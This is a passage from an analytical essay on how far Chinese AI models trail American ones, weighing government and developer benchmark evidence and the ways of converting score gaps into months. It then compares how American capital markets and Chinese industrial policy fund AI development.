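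K3 was therefore a clear advance on the previous Chinese model but still well short of the frontier. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has substantial caveats. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The American models also ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

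These scores are not a good guide to K3's general ability, because cybersecurity is probably one of its weaker fields. K3 also did poorly in advanced mathematics, scoring about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%. But it ranked first in the world on a test of web design (both results from The Decoder).

The British institute has also estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. NDTV reports that the longer lag held for most of 2025 and that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had narrowed it. This is the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, and it comes from a government outside the rivalry, though hardly a neutral one. It doesn't fit easily with the flat trend in Epoch's scores, but the two ranges overlap, and a shift of two or three months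 is about as large as the uncertainty in either source.

### Whether the tests are fair

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China. A finding that Chinese models trail suits the department because it suggests that the controls are working. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular discussion thread in which programmers called the DeepSeek evaluation "a hit piece". They complained that secret tests are tilted against open-weight models, because the models' developers can't prepare for them.

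CAISI responds that it committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That rules out running thirty benchmarks and publishing only the ten that suit the tester, but it doesn't rule out choosing fields where American models were already known to be strong. Giving cybersecurity a fifth of the weight is reasonable for a security agency, but an organization interested in office work or tutoring would have chosen differently.

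The complaint about secrecy is weaker as stated, since nobody is supposed to prepare for a secret test. A stronger version is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the American companies could in principle have seen the questions after the first tests, while Z.ai could not. There is no sign that anyone took advantage of this.

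Two of the nine benchmarks listed in the DeepSeek evaluation were secret, but they carried roughly 30% of the weight because one of them was the only test of abstract reasoning, which counted for a fifth of the total. By July CAISI had dropped that test from its overall score, leaving one secret benchmark out of fifteen, and GLM-5.2 still came out six months behind. So the secret tests can't be the main source of the lag.

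CAISI tried to get good results from the Chinese models. It used the prompt Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy of the model worked properly.

The most persuasive evidence for a sceptic should be Epoch AI's index, which relies heavily on public benchmarks and developers' self-reported scores but nearly matches CAISI's results. Bias at CAISI, an American agency, could not explain both sets of results. In Epoch AI's table, V4 Pro scores 149.2 points and GPT-5, the eight-month-old American model that CAISI also found comparable, scores 150. GLM-5.2 is one point below GPT-5.2, which is slightly less favourable to Z.ai than CAISI's finding.

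### What Chinese developers claim

Chinese developers' published results imply much shorter lags. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which CAISI notes were then about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar amounts of text. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months earlier and Opus 4.8 three weeks earlier, so Z.ai's claim implies a lag of between three weeks and two months. CAISI disputed this for coding, measuring GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

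Moonshot was more modest about Kimi K3, writing that its overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark, who has a stake in the comparison as a co-founder of Anthropic, found K3 somewhat brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it for benchmarks.

Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks supports its concession. In the essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 30 benchmarks on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 12 on which it beat Fable 5. The list contained no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics, the areas where outside testers found K3 weakest.

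None of these three developers claimed to lead overall. Their figures put Chinese models a few weeks to two months behind, close to the two or three months that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua concedes. Outside testers found a lag of six to eight months for the same models. The dispute is mainly about the size of the lag. The outside testers are more believable, because developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and every lab, American or Chinese, prefers those its model does well on.

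### How long catching up would take

All the lags cited so far measure the age of the American models that Chinese models now match. Chinese labs may need a different amount of time to match today's best American model. The two figures are equal if both countries' models improve at the same steady rate, but if American models improve faster, catching up will take longer than the measured lag.

scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3 in July, using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. Looking back, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward-looking figure, the target was Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had offered to selected partners from 7 April. Its score had to be inferred from Anthropic's own index and came out at about 161. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave a match in March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a range of roughly nine to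 fourteen.

The eleven-month estimate now looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI's later figure for K3, 157.3, was almost two points higher than the preliminary one. scaling01 found Moonshot improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, it would have matched Mythos Preview's 161 in just over three months, in late October 2026, six and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch.

In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi observed that K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, which suggested an ordinary step forward rather than a sudden leap. The revised score was higher and put K3 slightly ahead of that trend, by perhaps a month or two of progress, which is a good result for Moonshot but still not a leap.

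Mythos Preview also shows how long an American lab can hold a model back. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February, more than three months before the public got a similarly capable model, Fable 5. scaling01 argues that American labs spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, perhaps by a month. If so, the gap between the two countries' internal models is larger than their released models suggest.

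Forecasts since then have been gloomier for China. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. Epoch AI's September scores are too old to test this because they predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models. But if the American frontier has kept to its trend in those scores, it stood near 169 points in early December. The best Chinese model would then need about 163 to be no more than five months behind, and a score of 158 or 159 would mean it was already nine months behind.

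## Why the measurements disagree

Estimates in the spring of 2026 put the best Chinese models 3%, two months, or eight months behind American ones. All of these estimates rested on real scores, but they differed in the tests used, the method of converting scores into time, or the American models counted. Even in May 2023, when nobody doubted the American lead, it ranged from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points depending on the benchmark (The Next Web, 2026).

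### DeepSeek V4 Pro's two lags

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with American models on 22 tests. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests with scores for both, and it beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17. Many of its losses were narrow, and the three models were roughly equal overall. Because the two American models were about two months old, CAISI took DeepSeek's data to imply a lag of two months, while its own tests implied a lag of eight months.

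DeepSeek described V4 Pro more cautiously than its table suggested, writing that the model's reasoning trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also interprets the report as an admission that V4 was level with models about half a year old.

DeepSeek also ran a private coding test of 30 tasks from its engineers' work. V4 Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old, passed 70%, a difference of one task. This result implies a longer lag than the mostly public tests in DeepSeek's main table.

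The two testers mostly agree where their tests overlap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both put V4 Pro about one point behind Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, DeepSeek reported a gap of 0.2 points and CAISI measured 5 points. CAISI attributes its generally lower scores on that test to differences in prompts, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may process. These differences matter, but they can't explain why one estimate of the lag is two months and the other is eight.

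The larger disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek's report left out. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), 16 on PortBench (rewriting a program in another programming language) and 17 on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out, meaning their questions are not public, so developers can't have trained on them.

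PortBench, a held-out test, seems to separate V4 Pro from the best American models mainly because it is hard. CAISI's table allows a rough check of whether DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro for the public tests, because it also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model. If V4 Pro's public scores were unusually inflated, it should beat GPT-5.4 mini on public tests and lose to it on held-out ones. But V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same on both the public SWE-bench Verified (74% and 73%) and PortBench (44% and 41%). V4 Pro had a somewhat larger lead on public mathematics contests, so DeepSeek may have tuned it a little. PortBench is the only held-out comparison here, because CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini.

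Leaving out a test isn't necessarily cherry-picking. DeepSeek builds models partly for Chinese office workers, and it had people compare answers from V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese without knowing which model wrote which. V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons. None of CAISI's nine benchmarks is comparable. DeepSeek wrote the tasks and judged the answers itself, which makes the result somewhat weaker evidence, but a user in Shanghai might reasonably care more about it than about results on hacking challenges.

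### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so a better model can't score noticeably higher. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro include both saturated and unsaturated tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
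| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The average gap is 2 points on the three mathematics contests and about 35 on the last three tests. Averaging all nine benchmarks gives 14 points. Weighting CAISI's five fields equally, as CAISI does when it estimates overall ability, gives 20. The same results can therefore produce an average gap anywhere from 2 to about 35 points, depending on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted.

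The contests consist of advanced high-school problems. OTIS-AIME has only 30 of them, so a gap of three points is about one problem. In July, CAISI used the same contests to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% and Mythos Preview 97.4%, but on PortBench they scored 42% and 80%. Their equal contest scores therefore aren't evidence that the two models are equally capable, even in mathematics. On research-level problems, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models.

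Saturation can hide a big difference in ability. GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success, which puts it less than three percentage points ahead on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 97% of the time, but as much as 58 points ahead on tasks of medium difficulty (79% against 21%).

Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because a model that almost succeeds can score zero, the same as one that gets nowhere. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% because the scoring gives credit for partial progress. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks if only the most serious result counts, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best American models averaged 20 tasks. K3's zero shows that it was behind, but not by how much.

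### Converting points to months

Suppose Chinese models stay exactly seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since. The lag in points is then:

- 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points at the earlier pace
- 14 × 7/12 = about 8 points at the later pace

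The lag in months hasn't changed, but the gap in ability has more than doubled. If five points still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, a seven-month lead once meant completing tasks about 1.6 times as long and now means about three times as long. An Epoch AI analysis using older data found a slightly smaller speed-up, of 90%, and dated it to April 2024, which would mean the gap in points has nearly doubled. thezvi similarly noted that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now".

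Someone who worries about when a dangerous ability will become available in an open-weight model needs the gap measured in months. For a company choosing between two models today, the gap in points is more useful, because it needs to know how much their abilities differ and not how many months one trails the other.

The same gap can also look small as a percentage and large as a time lag. On Epoch AI's scale, V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. The 9.4-point gap is 6% of GPT-5.5's score, but it is also eight months of progress at the recent pace. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for Arena's ratings.

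Even analysts who agree on every score can report lags two months apart, because they can convert scores into months in different ways. V4 Pro's score falls between those of two OpenAI models, o3-pro from June 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025. scaling01 describes three ways to handle such cases. Counting from o3-pro, which V4 Pro had definitely passed, gives a lag of ten and a half months. Counting from GPT-5, which it had not quite matched, gives eight and a half. Fitting a line through the American records and finding where V4 Pro's score lies on it gives about nine.

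### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure the age of the American model that a Chinese lab has just matched. The forward-looking lag, the time from the launch of today's best American model until a Chinese lab matches it, can be quite different.

If the best American model leads by *D* points, the American frontier has been rising by *a* points a year and the Chinese frontier will rise by *c*, then

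- the American frontier passed the Chinese model's level *D*/*a* years ago
- Chinese models will reach the American model's level *D*/*c* years from now

The forward-looking lag also includes any time since the American model's release. For a given gap in points, the backward-looking lag gets shorter when American models improve faster, so Chinese models can appear fewer months behind without closing the gap in points.

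Whether the frontier includes models not offered to the public was central to the argument over Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in July that China had caught up. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that he rejected the conventional estimate that China was six to eight months behind because K3 trailed only the newest American models on sale. scaling01 objected that the frontier should include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April but not offered to the public.

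Adding Mythos Preview changed the forward-looking lag but not the backward-looking one, because K3 was still far below it. scaling01's eleven-month estimate used the trend for all leading Chinese models. On Moonshot's own, steeper trend, the company would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after that model's April launch.

The starting date is also debatable. A Chinese match on 23 December would come ten months after Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview (perhaps not the final one), but only six and a half months after the public got Claude Fable 5, which had a similar score.

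Internal dates are better for studying what the labs can do, and public dates are better for studying what customers can buy. Internal dates are harder to use fairly because DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish when their staff first get access to a model. Adding unreleased American models while ignoring unreleased Chinese ones makes the gap look larger. The extra month that scaling01 allows for American safety testing is a plausible guess.

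### Indexes with a lot of coding

K3's lag in July depended at least as much on the kind of work tested. The first row of the table comes from Axios and the others from scaling01.

| Measure | Kimi K3's position in July 2026 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding test | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
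| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

By scaling01's count, short coding problems and tasks carried out by agents made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, while Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of ability. Extending the trends on each index, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

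One plausible explanation is that coding is unusually easy to train for. A computer can check whether a program works, so a lab can have its model attempt thousands of problems and reinforce whatever succeeds. Every lab can also see from the popular benchmarks which skills to practise. But "coding" is too broad a category for this explanation. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, yet GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 7 points on the first and 34 on the second. An index of only coding tests could still show a large American lead if those tests were like PortBench.

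Scores also depend on how much effort a model puts into each answer. thezvi notes that Moonshot reported K3's results at maximum effort, where it used far more text per task than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol typically use in similar tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro's score on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 0.4% when it answered immediately to 27% at high effort and 38% at maximum effort. Comparing models at maximum effort is a fair way to find out what they can do, but comparing them at equal cost or equal length could easily change their ranking.

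### Self-reported scores

Much of the published evidence comes from developers testing their own models. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study by Sam Donahue for the AI safety research programme SPAR, examined how much this distorts the comparison, using data up to March 2026 on 447 models and 291 benchmarks. Of about 130,000 possible model-benchmark pairs, it found only 194 in which a developer's score could be checked against an independent one.

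In those cases the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). Chinese labs did not exaggerate significantly more or less than American ones. If labs in both countries exaggerated equally, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 29% of the time (*p* = 0.29). With so few cases, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result counts against dismissing Chinese scores while taking American ones at face value.

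A five-point bias matters most when someone mixes self-reported and independent scores. If a Chinese model really trails by five points, comparing its developer's score with an independent score for the American model will, on average, make them look equal. Comparing two self-reported scores is safer, since the exaggeration should largely cancel.

The study also compared the countries' best models on three overall measures. The gap was 6.8% on a weighted composite of 14 benchmarks, 3 to 5% on Epoch AI's index, and 1.4% on a new estimate of ability based only on independent tests. Donahue attributes the 1.4% to removing inflated self-reported scores. That is hard to reconcile with the study's other result. If labs in both countries exaggerate about equally, removing the exaggeration should leave the gap largely unchanged. The three measures also use different scales, so some of the nearly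 fivefold range may come from comparing percentages of unlike things. A figure such as "3% behind" therefore means very little without the name of the measure.

### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would use tasks that no developer had seen, fix the mix of fields in advance, and be run by a tester whom both countries had reason to trust. The tasks would need to be hard enough to leave the best models room for improvement, but not so hard that weaker models succeeded too rarely to be ranked. The tester would give every model the same budget and include the best models that each country's labs had built, released or not.

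The uncertainty about whether CAISI chose the right tests is much larger than the statistical error in its results. V4 Pro performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, so the American frontier had been rising by roughly 55 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate, but this margin covers only chance variation on the tests it chose.

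The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 comes closest in some respects. Its simulated company network was hard but not impossible. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. But the assessment covers only cybersecurity, one of the two governments is a party to the rivalry, and testers can disagree even within that field. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out. scaling01 interprets the British institute's results on simulated networks as showing that GLM-5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was then nearly seven months old.

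American labs will sometimes let a government test a model that they withhold from the public, as CAISI's testing of Mythos Preview shows. A neutral tester would need similar access to closed Chinese models, and some assurance that no company kept the questions its servers received. To convert the scores into a gap in months, the tester would also have to run at least a year's worth of older American models on the same tasks.

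## The view that the two industries rest on different foundations

Many analysts see a contest between two economic systems behind the gap between American and Chinese AI, whatever its exact size. They see American frontier AI as a product of capital markets, because private investors, stock exchanges and the profits of a few very large companies pay for it. They see Chinese AI as a product of industrial policy, because the government makes AI a national priority and steers money, electricity and customers towards it. A commentary in Caixin Global contrasts a market-driven American system with a top-down Chinese one, where state bodies and local governments carry out national objectives.

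Testing this view mostly means tracing how each industry is funded. That is fairly easy in the United States, where listed companies report their spending every quarter. In China, much of the money passes through several layers of funds, and some state support isn't financial.

### From American investors to data centres

American labs raise much of their money in venture rounds, selling new shares to private investors at an agreed company valuation. OpenAI raised $40 billion this way in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Quid, counted 28 AI funding events of more than $1 billion worldwide that year, up from 15 in 2024. A few deals dominate the totals, and OpenAI's round alone equals 14% of all private AI investment in the United States in 2025.

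The labs spend much of this money renting computing power. Epoch AI estimates cited by Stanford put OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion and Anthropic's at $6.8 billion. Customers pay a growing part of the bill. By early 2026 OpenAI's sales were running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, while the estimate for Z.ai was $53 million.

Cloud companies own the data centres, and their construction budgets dwarf the labs' venture rounds. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year they expect to spend $720 to $740 billion:

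- Amazon, $220 billion
- Google, $195 to $205 billion
- Microsoft, $170 billion
- Meta, $135 to $145 billion

These totals include some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate AI spending somewhat.

The profits that fund this construction come largely from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and software, some of which are slowing down. Amazon's advertising sales grew by 11% in the third quarter, the lowest rate since it began reporting them separately in 2022. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that the big technology companies increasingly borrow, sell shares and sign multibillion-dollar data-centre deals to keep building. Stock-market investors also finance smaller specialists. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised $1.5 billion when it listed its shares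 in March 2025.

Long contracts tie the labs to the companies that build their data centres. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That is an average of $60 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026. Oracle can justify building the data centres because OpenAI has promised to pay for them, but OpenAI can keep that promise only if its sales multiply or investors cover the shortfall. The best argument for calling American frontier AI a product of capital markets is that a government unwilling to spend this far ahead of revenue would not have built the same industry.

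Direct federal funding is tiny by comparison. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an amount the four technology companies spend on capital projects every nine days at their pace in the third quarter of 2026. But Washington also intervenes in ways that aren't counted as grants.

### What Chinese plans do

The Chinese side starts with government plans. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 made AI a strategic technology, and the government wants China to lead the world in it by 2030. Such plans don't give labs money, but they change what officials and investors do. Wang describes the process in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, drawing on interviews with Chinese investors and startup employees. When Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities rewrite the mandates of their investment funds to show alignment.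 Private investors then move their money the same way, and founders follow the investors.

Humanoid robots are one example. In guidelines published in November 2023, the industry ministry called them a potentially disruptive technology. Local governments soon issued action plans and set up dedicated funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese startups working on robots and other AI in physical machines raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 funding rounds.

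The "AI Plus" initiative follows a similar route from policy document to market. The government first outlined it in the 2024 annual work report. An action plan followed in August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 (Johnson, 2025). The initiative then went into the recommendations for the 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes this as promoting AI from a tool of the digital economy to a central driver of national modernisation. AI Plus mainly promotes the use of AI, so it helps labs by finding them customers rather than by paying for training.

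The current five-year plan also covers chip supply, and Brookings notes that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in semiconductors. The US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), argues that state intervention is broadening across the Chinese economy. The Chamber has an interest in making this argument because its members compete with subsidised Chinese companies, but the sequence of AI plans since 2017 also supports it.

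### How state funds reach companies

The main channel for state money is the guidance fund, an investment fund that a national or local government sets up to earn a return and support chosen industries. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure. A government agency manages the fund, can veto its investments, and contributes money from taxes and land sales. State-owned companies and state banks also contribute.

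Wang puts the capital committed to guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. Committed capital has been promised but not necessarily paid in. The total includes partnerships that build ordinary infrastructure. Excluding those, the remaining funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

Beijing also runs national funds for particular technologies.

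| National fund | Launched | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | The same |
| Chip fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
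| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Young companies in AI, chips, quantum technology and drugs |

Together, the three chip funds are more than eleven times the size of the dedicated AI fund. Most of this national money therefore helps a lab like DeepSeek only indirectly and after some years, if companies such as the chipmaker SMIC turn it into chips the lab can use.

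Stanford and Brookings both describe the venture fund as worth $138 billion, but Wang's account suggests that this is the total the fund is meant to mobilise over its lifetime, including regional and private money. The 100 billion yuan in the table is about a tenth of that total.

Money from Beijing usually passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a company. The national venture fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds typically managed by private venture firms. This brings in people who know the industry, but each layer adds its own conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. They often require a company to put some of the money back into the local economy, so the company may spend on a project that its business wouldn't justify.

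Private managers add repayment terms. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target, such as listing its shares by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. So even if a fund nominally waits fifteen or twenty years for its return, a startup may have to repay the money in three to five. These terms are poorly suited to AI research, which takes years and may fail.

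The state's role in Chinese venture capital has grown partly because other investors left. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Political tension and American limits on investment drove many of them out. Beijing's 2021 campaign against its internet companies and tighter rules on wealth-management products hurt private Chinese investors. In 2024, when private fundraising was very weak, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money that outside investors put into Chinese venture funds. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that government venture activity has risen rapidly since 2014 and that its growth has gradually overtaken that of private funds.

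These figures are better evidence of divergence than the plans because they cover several years. They also make it harder to call the divergence deliberate, since the government's own rules had helped empty the market before it took over part of it.

### Computing power, electricity and contracts

Some state support makes computing cheaper. Local governments issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. A startup with a voucher can train a larger model for the same money, or spend the savings on staff. Chen, in *China's sovereign AI*, describes the vouchers alongside public computing platforms and policies that promote Chinese chips in new data centres. The support is therefore also meant to create demand for Chinese chips that many developers would not otherwise choose.

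China's government also plans where data centres go. Under the "East Data, West Compute" policy, formalised in 2021, it is building computing hubs in the country's crowded east and in western regions with plentiful clean energy, as part of a planned national network (Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025)). MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* explains that export controls affect hardware more than data or talent, so Beijing hopes its strength in building infrastructure will let it get more out of the chips it has.

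The results have been uneven. Developers in China proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the country's west. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects, according to Wang. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025) also mentions poorly built data centres and adds that China's total computing power remained far below America's. Underused data centres spread across several provinces are of little use to a lab that needs thousands of good chips in one place.

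Electricity is a more solid advantage. Brookings reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that its additions over four years equal the entire American power system. This helps every Chinese data centre, including those that get no discount from a local government. But most of the capacity serves factories, homes and electric vehicles, so AI is benefiting from general industrial policy rather than from a policy made for it.

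Finally, the state is a customer. Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, according to Beraja, Peng and colleagues. The American contracts and grants that Stanford counted average $1.7 billion a year, but the comparison is rough because the two definitions of AI probably differ. A company that sells to a police force or a hospital earns revenue without giving up shares, and sometimes gets access to data that no private customer has. Local governments also finance research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does basic research, trains researchers and works on technical standards.

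### Stanford's 23-to-1 comparison

The most quoted evidence for the contrast is private investment in AI in 2025, which was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited by CIW. The figures cover financing such as venture capital and private equity deals in AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the American total was about 110 times the Chinese one.

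Stanford's growth rates show that the gap in private investment is widening quickly. American investment rose by 160.2% in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32.2%, which implies totals of about $110 billion and $9.4 billion for 2024. The ratio was therefore about 12 to 1 in 2024, compared with 4 to 1 for 2013 to 2024 as a whole.

Stanford warns that its comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. It cites an estimate by Beraja, Peng and colleagues that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Adding the $184 billion to Chinese private investment up to 2023 gives $294 billion, compared with about $362 billion of private investment in the United States. So the two countries may have invested similar amounts in AI companies up to 2023, with most of China's investment coming from the state.

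That calculation probably makes China look stronger than it is. Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by searching official registrations for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". The search found 1.4 million companies, very few of which could have been building anything like a frontier model. The $184 billion went to 9,623 of them, an average of $19 million each. Some money may also appear in both totals, because many companies had government and private investors.

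No comparable estimate exists for state funds in 2025. If they invested most of the $184 billion between 2015 and 2023, they averaged about $20 billion a year. Adding $20 billion for 2025 would raise the Chinese total to about $32 billion and cut the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. State funds can therefore explain a good part of the published gap, but to close it they would have had to invest more than $270 billion in AI companies in 2025, far more than anything in their record.

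Stanford's figures also leave out what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits, on data centres for example, because no financing event takes place. Counting this spending widens the American lead. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings compares this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and Microsoft's total capital budget for 2026 is $170 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the four American companies together spent as much every 23 days as Alibaba plans to spend in three years.

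ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei also spend heavily. But even if five Chinese companies each invested as much as Alibaba plans to, their total would be about $88 billion a year, less than an eighth of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what is counted.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2024 | $471 billion | $119 billion | 4 |
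| Private AI investment to 2023, plus Chinese state funds | $362 billion | $294 billion | 1.2 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 110 |
| Largest cloud company's yearly investment (Amazon in 2026, Alibaba's plan) | $220 billion | $18 billion | 12 |

Adding the rows together could count the same money twice. Investors give money to Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon builds more data centres, so the same dollar can appear as both private investment and capital spending. A dollar also buys different things in the two countries. Construction is cheaper in China, but export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, however much they are willing to pay.

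The omissions therefore don't overturn Stanford's comparison, but they do change its meaning. The US lead in money comes from established companies as well as startups, and the established companies spend more than the startups' investors do. China's weakness in private finance is also recent, so the models of 2023 and 2024 were developed when funding in the two countries was much more even than the 2025 figures suggest.

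### Whether Chinese state support works

Large government spending doesn't prove that industrial policy has produced good AI, since governments can waste money. Two studies by overlapping groups of economists provide the most careful evidence, although neither is about chatbots.

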